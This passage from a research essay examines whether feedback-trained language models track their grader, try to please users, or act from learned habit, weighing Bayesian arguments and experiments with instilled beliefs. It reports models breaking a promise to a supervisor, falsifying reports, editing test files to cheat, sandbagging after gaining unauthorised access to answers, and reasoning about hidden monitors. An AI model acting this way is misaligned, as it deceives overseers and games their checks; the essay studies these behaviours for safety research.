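3. The model could know both of these things, because it has read a great deal about what people like and has had thousands of its own answers scored.
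4. Training makes the feature more common anyway.

Therefore, the model is serving its grader and not its users.

We often reason this way about people. If a waiter can see that a guest is full but still offers dessert on evenings when the manager pays a bonus for it, we conclude that the waiter is working for the bonus.

### Testing the premises

Reward models generally favour bold text and penalise expressions of doubt, but they differ in how they score length. We therefore have to check whether each model's own grader rewards a given feature.

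The claim about users is the weakest of the four. Hardly anyone wants a confident mistake, but people chose lists about as often as reward models did, voted for longer answers in Chatbot Arena, and gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. A model trying to please users might have developed these three features too.

The strongest models can work out a good deal about what their users want. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can explain accurately why one of its stylistic tricks doesn't work on a particular reader, and can add correct details that the reader hadn't mentioned. Small models may know much less, especially about their graders. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model never saw the biased pairs used to train its reward model. It could have learned about the reward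 model's bias toward bold text only from its own scores, and its use of bold could have grown without it learning about that bias. A model could also know what its users and its grader want without using that knowledge to produce its answers.

Training made answers longer and bolder in several experiments. The evidence that it increased agreement is weaker, since much of the agreement was already present after SFT. In NVIDIA's run, most of the added length was in reasoning that was not given to the reward model.

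Even if all four premises are true of some model, the conclusion doesn't follow. We know that the waiter heard about the bonus and behaved differently because of it, but as Shapira and colleagues' formula showed, a language model can come to use more bold text whether or not it represents its grader.

### How much should amplification change our minds?

The argument may still be good evidence, even if it isn't a proof. Bayes' rule tells us how good:

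$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{\sum_{H'}P(H')\,P(E\mid H')}$$

H is one of the three explanations (user-pleasing, grader-tracking or learned habit), and E is the observation that training increased a feature that graders like and users don't. P(H) is the probability we gave the explanation before seeing E, and P(E|H) is the probability of E if the explanation is true. The sum runs over all three explanations.

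Suppose we start with no favourite, so each explanation has a probability of one third. A model that was trying to please its users would be unlikely to move towards something they dislike, though it might misjudge them, so let the evidence have a probability of 0.2 in that case. If the model was tracking its grader, the feature would very probably grow. It would also very probably grow if training was reinforcing a habit, so let the probability be 0.9 in both cases. These numbers are only illustrative. The equal priors cancel, which gives

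$$P(\text{user-pleasing}\mid E)=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.9+0.9}=0.10$$

and 0.9/2.0 = 0.45 for each of the others. The evidence counts strongly against user-pleasing but leaves grader-tracking and habit exactly level.

Habit and grader-tracking stay equally likely because the evidence is equally probable under both, which should be nearly true in practice. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that motives which are equally good at earning reward produce the same behaviour during training and diverge only afterwards. Finding more features that grew in the same way wouldn't help to distinguish the two. If a second feature provided independent evidence, the probability of user-pleasing would fall to about 2%, while the other two would rise to 49% each. Someone who started out thinking habit twice as likely as grader-tracking would still think so after seeing the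 evidence.

If users partly like the feature, even the case against user-pleasing gets weaker. In the middle row of the table, we think there is a 50% chance that they like it, so the probability of the evidence under user-pleasing is 0.55, halfway between 0.2 and 0.9.

| Do users like the feature? | P(E) under user-pleasing | User-pleasing | Grader-tracking | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
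| No | 0.2 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Even chance | 0.55 | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| Yes | 0.9 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The figure of 0.2 may be too low for another reason. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a model that loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer that a faulty test expects. Training might make the model want to hard-code answers, or it might make the model believe that its developers wanted it to. Similarly, a grader that favours long answers could teach a model that users like them. The model would still be trying to please its users, but it would have learned a false belief about them from the grader.

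The calculation also treats the three explanations as exclusive, although more than one could be true of the same model.

### What does reward leave behind in a model?

Amplification can't separate grader-tracking from habit, so how we interpret it depends largely on which one we expect training to produce. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a model trained with reward doesn't generally end up pursuing reward. As Mallen and Shlegeris describe this view, reward "chisels" patterns into the model, and particular contexts then activate them.

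A robot might earn a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. Its network is processing trash and bins just before each reward, so training strengthens whatever led from seeing trash to picking it up. Training doesn't strengthen thoughts about the reward if none helped produce the action. The robot may later find out that a button delivers the reward and still have no inclination to press it.

Training selects models that earn reward, but this doesn't show that it produces models whose goal is reward, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If every bin in training is red, a robot that heads for red objects will do as well as one whose goal is reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet many people use contraception.

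Some experimental evidence suggests that training can leave a model with goals other than reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove what the agents pursued there, and goals learned early could persist and influence later ones. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

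The robot is also an imperfect analogy for language models, because they are trained on text about raters, reward models and benchmarks before feedback training begins. A model might therefore produce the thought "graders like lists" early in feedback training. If that thought led to a list and the list scored well, training would strengthen the thought just as it strengthened the robot's response to trash.

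One reason *Scheming AIs* gives for expecting models to pursue reward is that developers can detect and penalise many of the alternatives. If a model has learned to follow its curiosity, for example, developers can put it in situations where curiosity earns no reward. A model that pursues reward would do well in every such situation. But training would penalise a habit of using bold text only if the grader preferred plain text on some prompts, which a grader that prefers bold everywhere never does.

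Mallen and Shlegeris argue more generally that a pattern in a model's thinking gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. The agent could earn the maximum because it wants reward, or because it has some long-term goal and expects high scores to help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. It could also have a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives that together earn the maximum. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests that such motives might favour, for example, saying sycophantic things to the user. A learned habit is a particularly simple part of a kludge.

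Mallen and Shlegeris argue that varied training should favour a general motive over a kludge. An agent has no ready-made habit for a new kind of task, but if it can work out what would score well, training will strengthen the motive that makes it act on that knowledge. The same will happen with the next new task. *Physics of RL* (2026) formalises this idea in a toy model, where the general motive's advantage depends on whether what the agent learns about pursuing reward in one environment carries over to others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that pursuing reward is a simple goal that generalises well across training.

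Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge reasons to expect the opposite. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each might be enough. Habits are also faster, because the model doesn't have to work out what the grader rewards before acting. But a reward-seeker can rely on fast habits too, a point Mallen and Shlegeris credit to Vivek Hebbar. Hebbar adds that the reward-seeker must know when to override those habits to behave differently from a kludge. A grader-tracking model could therefore use bullet points from habit in almost every chat, and show what it was tracking only when bullet points would lower its reward.

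For features such as bold text, habit still seems the more likely explanation. A chat reward model scores answers on every subject, and if the same formatting raises the score on all of them, a model gains little by inferring the grader's preferences each time. nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same when circumstances change, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to them. A model's verbal tics look like reflexes, while an agent that tries to steal an answer key, fails, and keeps looking for another way to get it is pursuing reward flexibly.

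Readers of the post disputed this. One argued that more varied training would probably make the reflexes more sophisticated and responsive to circumstances, which would blur the distinction. Another, a co-author of Højmark and colleagues' study, objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. nostalgebraist already agreed with that, but thought the unwanted behaviour seen in everyday use was almost entirely reflexive.

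A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily settle whether it tracks its grader. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher recalls that many people took OpenAI's o3 model to be simply a reward-seeker, based on its reasoning near the end of its reinforcement learning. The researcher thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

### Why agreement is the hardest case

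A sycophantic model has to infer its user's opinions in order to agree with them, so we should expect it to represent those opinions. This doesn't show that it is trying to please the user, because it would need the same information to earn a high score from a grader that rewards agreement. Similarly, a hotel receptionist whose manager grades them on friendliness has to notice each guest's mood, and being good at this doesn't show whether they care about the guest or the grade.

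A habit can also depend on the user's opinions. A model that follows the rule "endorse whatever view the prompt expresses" has to detect the view, but it doesn't need to represent what the user wants or what the grader rewards.

The difference should be easiest to see with a user who wants to be corrected. Suppose an economist asks a chatbot to find flaws in a draft paper, and the model has information from earlier conversations that this person dislikes praise. A user-pleasing model should criticise the paper, but so would a grader-tracking model that represented its grader as rewarding whatever the user asks for, or a model with a habit of following instructions. The case becomes informative if the grader rewards praise even for this user. A user-pleasing model would then criticise the paper, while a grader-tracking model would praise it, as would a model whose training had reinforced praise.

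### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table gives each explanation's predictions for five situations, assuming that the model originally acquired the feature because its grader rewarded it.

| Situation | User-pleasing | Grader-tracking | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a short answer | Shortens it, even if the grader prefers length | Shortens it if it expects the grader to reward that | Shortens it if training reinforced following such requests |
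| The model knows this user's tastes | Follows them, even if they are unusual | Follows them where it expects the grader to approve | Changes little, unless they trigger a trained pattern |
| The model learns that its grader's taste has changed | Doesn't change | Changes without further training | Doesn't change until further training |
| The grader can't see the feature | Keeps it only if the user likes it | Drops it, unless it raises the score in some other way | Keeps it |
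| The model learns that its grader has a taste it never met in training | Doesn't change | Adapts to the new taste | Doesn't change |

To predict what a grader-tracking model will do, we need to know what it believes about its grader, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the model acts from habit instead, we need to know what its training reinforced, because a habit can be as simple as always using headings or as specific as using them unless the user objects.

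### When users ask for less

Models shorten their answers on request, but to different degrees. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked for brevity. For multiple-choice questions, the brevity prompt asked for the letter of the answer and one sentence of explanation. Large models cut their median answer by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78. Given the same instructions, small models cut theirs by only 15%.

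These results rule out a habit of writing at a fixed length, at least in the large models, but not a habit that instructions can override. Feedback training also rewards following instructions, so it could produce such a habit. For the same reason, a model that tracks its grader would often follow instructions too. The small models' weak response isn't good evidence that they track users less, since they may just be worse at following instructions.

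The wording of the request also matters. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) recommends giving a word count, a range, an upper limit, or a very small number of sentences or paragraphs. Phrases such as "short and to the point" can help when the request also includes a clear length target. A model trying to please its user should respond to a plain wish for less text, but it may not know how much less the user wants. A preference for exact numbers is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

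Many answers are longer than they need to be. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, shortened them by changing how the model decides when to stop, with checks that the answer was complete. The shorter answers scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for the unmodified models' answers and 6.46 for answers cut off at a matching length. The models could evidently write shorter answers that were rated only slightly lower.

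Stylistic habits seem harder to correct than length. nostalgebraist finds that Fable 5 has great difficulty dropping a stylistic trick even after agreeing that it doesn't work on the user. This would be surprising if the model were acting on its picture of the user. It might continue if it expected its grader to reward the trick regardless of the user. But a grader that reads the whole conversation would see the user's complaint, so a model trying to look helpful to that grader should also stop. Habit is the simplest explanation. The evidence is anecdotal, however, and a controlled test would compare how often the trick appears before and after the complaint.

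nostalgebraist has also noticed a difference when a task includes a visible score. If a judge's score comes back after each attempt, models fixate on raising it and find solutions that satisfy the judge but miss the point. If the models instead see the judge's criteria as a description of what the user wants, their solutions are much better, though perhaps slightly worse by the judge's own standard. This was an informal comparison, but it suggests that a single model may behave like a grader-tracker in one setting and not in another.

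### When the model knows the user

Some of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results on personalisation look like user-pleasing, because the models challenged users more often when the users seemed open to disagreement. Without any user profile, the 14 models failed to challenge claims that needed correcting in 34.2% of cases when the test message made the user seem closed to disagreement, 16.6% when the user seemed moderately open, and 14.0% when the user seemed very open.

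But they could have learned to do this from a grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that people preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed less open. A reward model trained on those choices would presumably reward more agreement with such users, so the same pattern could come from a model that tracks its grader or from a habit that depends on the user's tone. The messages at different levels of openness also contained different claims, which may explain some of the gap.

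Placing a user profile directly before the message increased unchallenged claims by 7 points. The increase fell to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions separated the profile from the message. The user's tastes were the same in both cases, so a model with a stable picture of the user should have shown about the same increase. The smaller increase is consistent with a habit of responding to nearby text, but the models may also have had trouble using information from so far back.

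Personal conversation also raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points without a profile. The rate rose even when the conversation came from a different invented user, so part of the effect may be a response to personal, sociable text in general. But nothing indicated to the models that the conversation came from someone else, so they may have been adapting to the apparent user.

A more direct test would be to give the model a profile of someone who hates flattery and wants their mistakes pointed out, then check whether it challenges that person more than others. If it did, even when its grader rewarded agreement with everyone, the best explanation would be that it was trying to please the user.

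### Changing the grader instead

We can tell grader-tracking from habit by changing what a model believes its grader rewards while keeping the user's wishes the same. A grader-tracking model should then behave differently. Information about the user can show whether a model is trying to please that user, but it often can't separate grader-tracking from habit.

In the earlier example, amplification left user-pleasing at 10% and grader-tracking and habit at 45% each. Suppose the model then learns that its grader now scores bold text lower, and that it would stop using bold with probability 0.8 if it were tracking its grader and 0.1 otherwise. If it stops, the probability of grader-tracking rises from 45% to 87%. If it keeps using bold, habit rises to 69% and grader-tracking falls to 15%. We would learn more about grader-tracking and habit from a single result of this kind than from any number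 of features that grew during training.

A grader bias that the model never encountered in training provides an even stricter test, because training can't have reinforced a habit that satisfies it. We know a model can learn to pursue what its grader favours, because Anthropic researchers deliberately trained one to exploit the biases of reward models. They tested how its behaviour generalised and concluded that it had internalised this objective. Ordinary feedback training isn't designed to teach that objective, so we can't assume it produces the same result.

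Such tests work only if the model believes what it learns about the grader. A model that keeps using bold text may be doing so out of habit, or it may not believe that the grader's taste has changed. Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled opposing beliefs about the grader in otherwise similar models and compared their behavior.

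## What do models do when grader and user want different things?

The simplest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

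But a model may not believe the prompt, or may take it for a test. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues chose as illustrations, one model suspected that a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Another sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, so it was tracking its grader, although its choice alone would have suggested that it was trying to please users.

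### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed models' beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook passages in which some false claim was true, and trained a model on them much as if they were ordinary web text. A model trained this way tends to treat the claim as background knowledge, and the prompt contains nothing suspicious for it to react to.

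Most of the claims concerned programming style. For example, a Python programmer can build the same list with a one-line comprehension or a for-loop that takes several lines. One copy of a model trained on documents stating that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy trained on documents stating the reverse. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about users. The documents described only what each party preferred. If they had also shown AI models acting on those preferences, the copies might simply have imitated those models.

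Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each wrote comprehensions:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(G_f,U_{\neg f})-\operatorname{logit}R(G_{\neg f},U_f),\qquad \operatorname{logit}R=\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

The first R is the share of answers with feature f, here comprehensions, from the copy that believes the grader prefers f and users don't. The second R is the share from the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is 1.39 in log-odds, or 30 percentage points. A positive gap means the model followed the grader's presumed preference, and a negative gap means it followed the users'. Log-odds help when a feature is already very common or very rare, because a feature that appears in 95% of answers can rise by only five percentage points.

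### Why one belief isn't enough

Giving the model a belief about users as well helps show whether it is tracking its grader. If a model learns only that its grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it looks like a grader-tracker, but it may have inferred that users like them too and be writing them for users.

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an invented EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. When the test models were taught only one belief, they all changed by about the same amount, whichever party they had learned to please.

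A simplified model of the choice shows how the second belief helps. Let G be 1 if the model believes the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the grader prefers loops, and let U be the same for users. If the log-odds of a comprehension are b + gG + uU, then g and u are the weights that the model gives to the grader and the users, and b covers everything else, including habit. The gap between the two copies is

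$$(b+g-u)-(b-g+u)=2(g-u).$$

The term b cancels, which removes any general effect of reading so much about comprehensions. If the model learned only the grader's preferences and treated them as the users' preferences too, the gap would be 2(g + u). A model that tracked only its users would then appear to track the grader strongly.

With this formula, a gap of zero may come from a model that ignores both the grader and the user, as a model acting from habit would, or from one that gives them equal weight. To help tell these cases apart, the researchers also set each party against an invented EU law, which they expected to have little influence on how a model writes code. A model that cared equally about its grader and its users should favour both over the law.

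### Can the test recognise a model that pleases users?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models with known aims. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified all three correctly. In the test of grader against users, for instance, the rate at which the grader-pleasing model used comprehensions differed by 81 points between the two sets of beliefs.

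On the other three sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this more to the particular model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned towards the grader on all four sets, and the extra training moved it towards users on every one. The researchers also think it learned its role the least well of the three models. When asked whom it served, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time.

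The user-pleasing model's actions don't support that last explanation. In new scenarios where the three parties wanted different things, it did what users wanted 72% of the time. The grader-pleasing model followed the grader 67% of the time, and the third model followed the leadership 70% of the time. With 54 trials each, these rates are too close to rank, but they don't suggest that the user-pleasing model was the weakest.

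A model that has learned to please users could still show a small gap in the grader's favour if the documents about graders are more believable or easier to recall during a coding task. Comparisons between two versions of the same model are more trustworthy, because any such difference between the documents should affect both versions.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-only stretch of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers tested three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. For each choice, they fine-tuned a model for both directions of all six pairings of the four parties, which made 36 models per checkpoint. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten sets, the code was part of a moral conflict, such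 as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU law. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps between the other parties stayed small. These checkpoints seem to have given users' preferences little more weight than those attributed to the imaginary EU law.

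The trend wasn't universal. The probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was above 95% on nine of the 14 sets, but only 17% on coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, where the gap had more likely shrunk.

In this experiment, "users" meant the worldwide community of programmers who use AI assistants, and the documents described what that community tends to prefer. A model trying to please the person in the conversation might reasonably ignore that community, especially if the person's own code used a different style. The results show that the grader's supposed taste came to matter more than users' collective taste, which isn't quite the same as overriding the wishes of the user who asked.

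### Did the later model just remember more?

On the ten added sets, about 11% of the late checkpoint's longest reasoning traces (the top fifth by length) contained something from the invented documents, compared with about 1% of the early checkpoint's. A model that recalls more of the documents could show a larger gap without favoring its grader more.

To test this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference correctly and got none wrong. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each of the three pairings with the grader. But at most 1.1% of early answers passed the filter on any of the ten added sets.

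The filter also didn't require a model to recall both preferences. In one transcript, the late checkpoint remembered that graders like single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that the leadership likes double ones. Thinking of the grader first may itself be a sign of grader-tracking, but the model wasn't knowingly choosing the grader over its developer.

Other checks revealed no better explanation. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the documents about equally well. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for each party. The trend also held when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain percentages instead of log-odds.

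The grader hasn't yet been compared with something closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide. A model that is better at programming might pay more attention to anything associated with code quality, including a code grader. The evidence also comes from a single training run.

### Breaking a promise

Choosing between two kinds of quotation mark harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while the leadership insists on honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

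Each copy then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint did so. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the percentages.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
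|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 for the late checkpoint and roughly doubled them for the early one. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. The model may have assumed this already. When it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise in most cases, even though its developer supposedly wanted the task finished at all costs. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect, regardless of whether the documents said the grader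 or the developer valued it.

In one transcript from the late checkpoint, unlike the one about quotation marks, the model considered both the developer and the grader. It recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that if it stayed honest, the unit tests would fail and the grader would mark it down. It made the promise already intending to break it. This is strong evidence that the model was tracking the grader in that one case, but the conflict was between grader and developer, and nobody repeated the honesty experiment with a conflict between grader and user.

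### Models that learned to cheat

If the test measures grader-tracking, models that have learned to exploit their graders should score higher on it. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two such models with RLVR. The training rewarded code that passed unit tests, no matter how, and the models learned to edit the test files.

On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. This average covers comparisons of the grader with users, the leadership and the EU law. Against users alone, the gap rose from 29 points to 83. Kimi K2.5, another open model, changed much less: its average gap rose from 2 points to 15, and its gap against users from 0 to 7. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b responded to the training faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly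 about reward.

The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so the larger gap suggests that the gpt-oss-120b model had learned something more general about satisfying graders than the single trick of marking difficult tests to be skipped. A model could cheat from habit using that trick, but the trick wouldn't make its behavior depend on whether a grader prefers comprehensions. This result comes close to the strictest test in the previous section's table of predictions, in which the grader has a preference that the model never encountered in training.

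Both models had trained in conditions that rewarded cheating, so their results don't show how much grader-tracking ordinary training produces. The original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader over users by 29 points on the same tasks, but whatever skewed the user-pleasing model's result may have skewed this one too.

There is some evidence that what models learn from cheating on code extends to other tasks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used coding tasks to find a direction in the activations of Qwen3.5-27B that separates reasoning about cheating from reasoning that declines to cheat. Steering the model with this direction also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language. They cite *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and others, 2025) among work on the danger that reward hacking leads to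 broader misalignment. However, a shared direction for cheating doesn't necessarily represent the grader, and the words most closely associated with one version of it include "trick" and "disguise".

### What models write about their graders

Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders in a model's written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on metagaming, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario". This is similar to a tabletop game player using knowledge that their character couldn't have.

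Metagaming became more common during the same stretch of o3's training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

Yet these thoughts predicted the model's actions poorly. In one test, it answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. As training went on, the model thought more about oversight and considered a wider range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions went up and down and ended near where it had started.

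Safety training had mixed effects. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

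Such thoughts are rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. If chatbots usually wrote long or flattering answers because they had reasoned in words about a grader, the figure should be far higher. The low figure fits the view that most everyday quirks are habits, though it doesn't rule out grader-tracking that never appears in the written reasoning.

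### Does thinking about a grader reveal a motive?

Critics of the metagaming work have objected that there is no clear line between what is in a prompt and what is outside it. One person may think the model should ignore how its answer will be marked, while another may set the same task and want the model to consider the marking, since that shows what a good answer is. The model can't know which person it is dealing with unless it thinks about who wrote the prompt and why, which is already metagaming. On this view, the researchers are mostly recording that the model read the prompt differently from how they intended, which reveals little about its motives.

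One of the post's authors agreed that the concept needs a better definition, but argued that some cases are clear, such as when a model considers whether a hidden monitor would catch it cheating even though the task mentions no monitor. The author also pointed out that the post doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself. The researchers had looked for the kind of villainous persona that other experiments have produced, but found none. They published one particularly confusing transcript to show how hard it can be to read a model's reasons.

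The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, since OpenAI also wrote that the reasons for the misaligned actions were "not directly interpretable" from the model's reasoning. The critics' point is strongest in chat, where the user who asks for a summary also judges it. A model that wonders how someone will judge its summary may only be working out what the user wants. That thought is evidence of grader-tracking when it leads the model away from the request, as it did when the user asked for an odd number.

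Højmark and colleagues add that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them. On tests they designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### Awareness that never reaches the page

A model's activations can represent the grader even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

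Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. Both this difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

A model that acted only from habit would have no such representation to remove, so habit can't fully explain Fable 5's behavior, at least in some training environments. But the representation may also contain information about what the task requires. If so, removing it could lower the model's reward even if the model was trying to do what its developers wanted. In their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues therefore describe the findings for both models as evidence of awareness of graders rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

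The system card for Claude Mythos describes a more deliberate case. The model had gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then handed in a worse solution than it could have because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It clearly had some kind of checker in mind. It is harder to say whether it wanted the score for its own sake or for some further purpose, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both.

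### Agreement that depends on the evaluator

None of these experiments tested length, tone or agreement in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues chose coding because its graders are easy to recognise and labs train heavily on it, and they limit their claims to the tasks they tested. If grader-tracking varies with context, as they expect, a coding test could miss grader-tracking that occurs in chat, or find it in a model whose chat answers come from habit.

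For agreement, the closest experiment comes from Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one-digit addition problems together with a user's answer, and the model had to judge whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s, which measured how suggestible the evaluator was:

| User's answer | Reward if the model calls it correct | Reward if the model calls it incorrect |
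|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more than correcting it when s is above 1, and less when s is below 1. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. In testing, the label described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, stricter than any the model had seen in training.

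Without labels, the trained model wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time, almost the same as before training (47.4%). The reward formula may explain this. If s was evenly spread over its range, it averaged 1, so without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer would bring the same average reward as correcting it. Labels unrelated to the reward didn't help either (47.6%). With accurate labels, wrong agreement under the strict evaluator fell to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

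The nine training runs behind that average had different results. In six, the model learned to adjust its answers to the label, but in the other three it went on agreeing much as before. So a third of the runs didn't produce a model that used the description of the evaluator, even though the description was in the prompt and the reward depended on it.

In the six successful runs, the model's agreement depended on the evaluator, even though the users' sums were just as wrong. The model may have been tracking the grader, or it may instead have learned a simpler rule, such as "the lower the number, the less I agree," which doesn't require representing an evaluator. That rule would have worked throughout training because the label predicted the reward, and it would also extend to the strict label at the end.

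Another experiment by Harris and colleagues shows that a model can learn to follow such labels through imitation alone, without any reward. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate politically slanted writing, with a label for the slant that the evaluator favoured. When they then asked for unbiased writing, an automated judge rated 64.8% of the model's paired answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels. The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 82.0%.

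Ordinary chat training doesn't label what the grader prefers. To adjust its agreement to the grader, a model would have to infer that preference and then act on it when the user wanted something else. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a chat model opposite beliefs. One copy would believe that graders reward agreement while users want correction, and the other would believe the reverse. Users with the same mistaken opinion would then talk to both copies.
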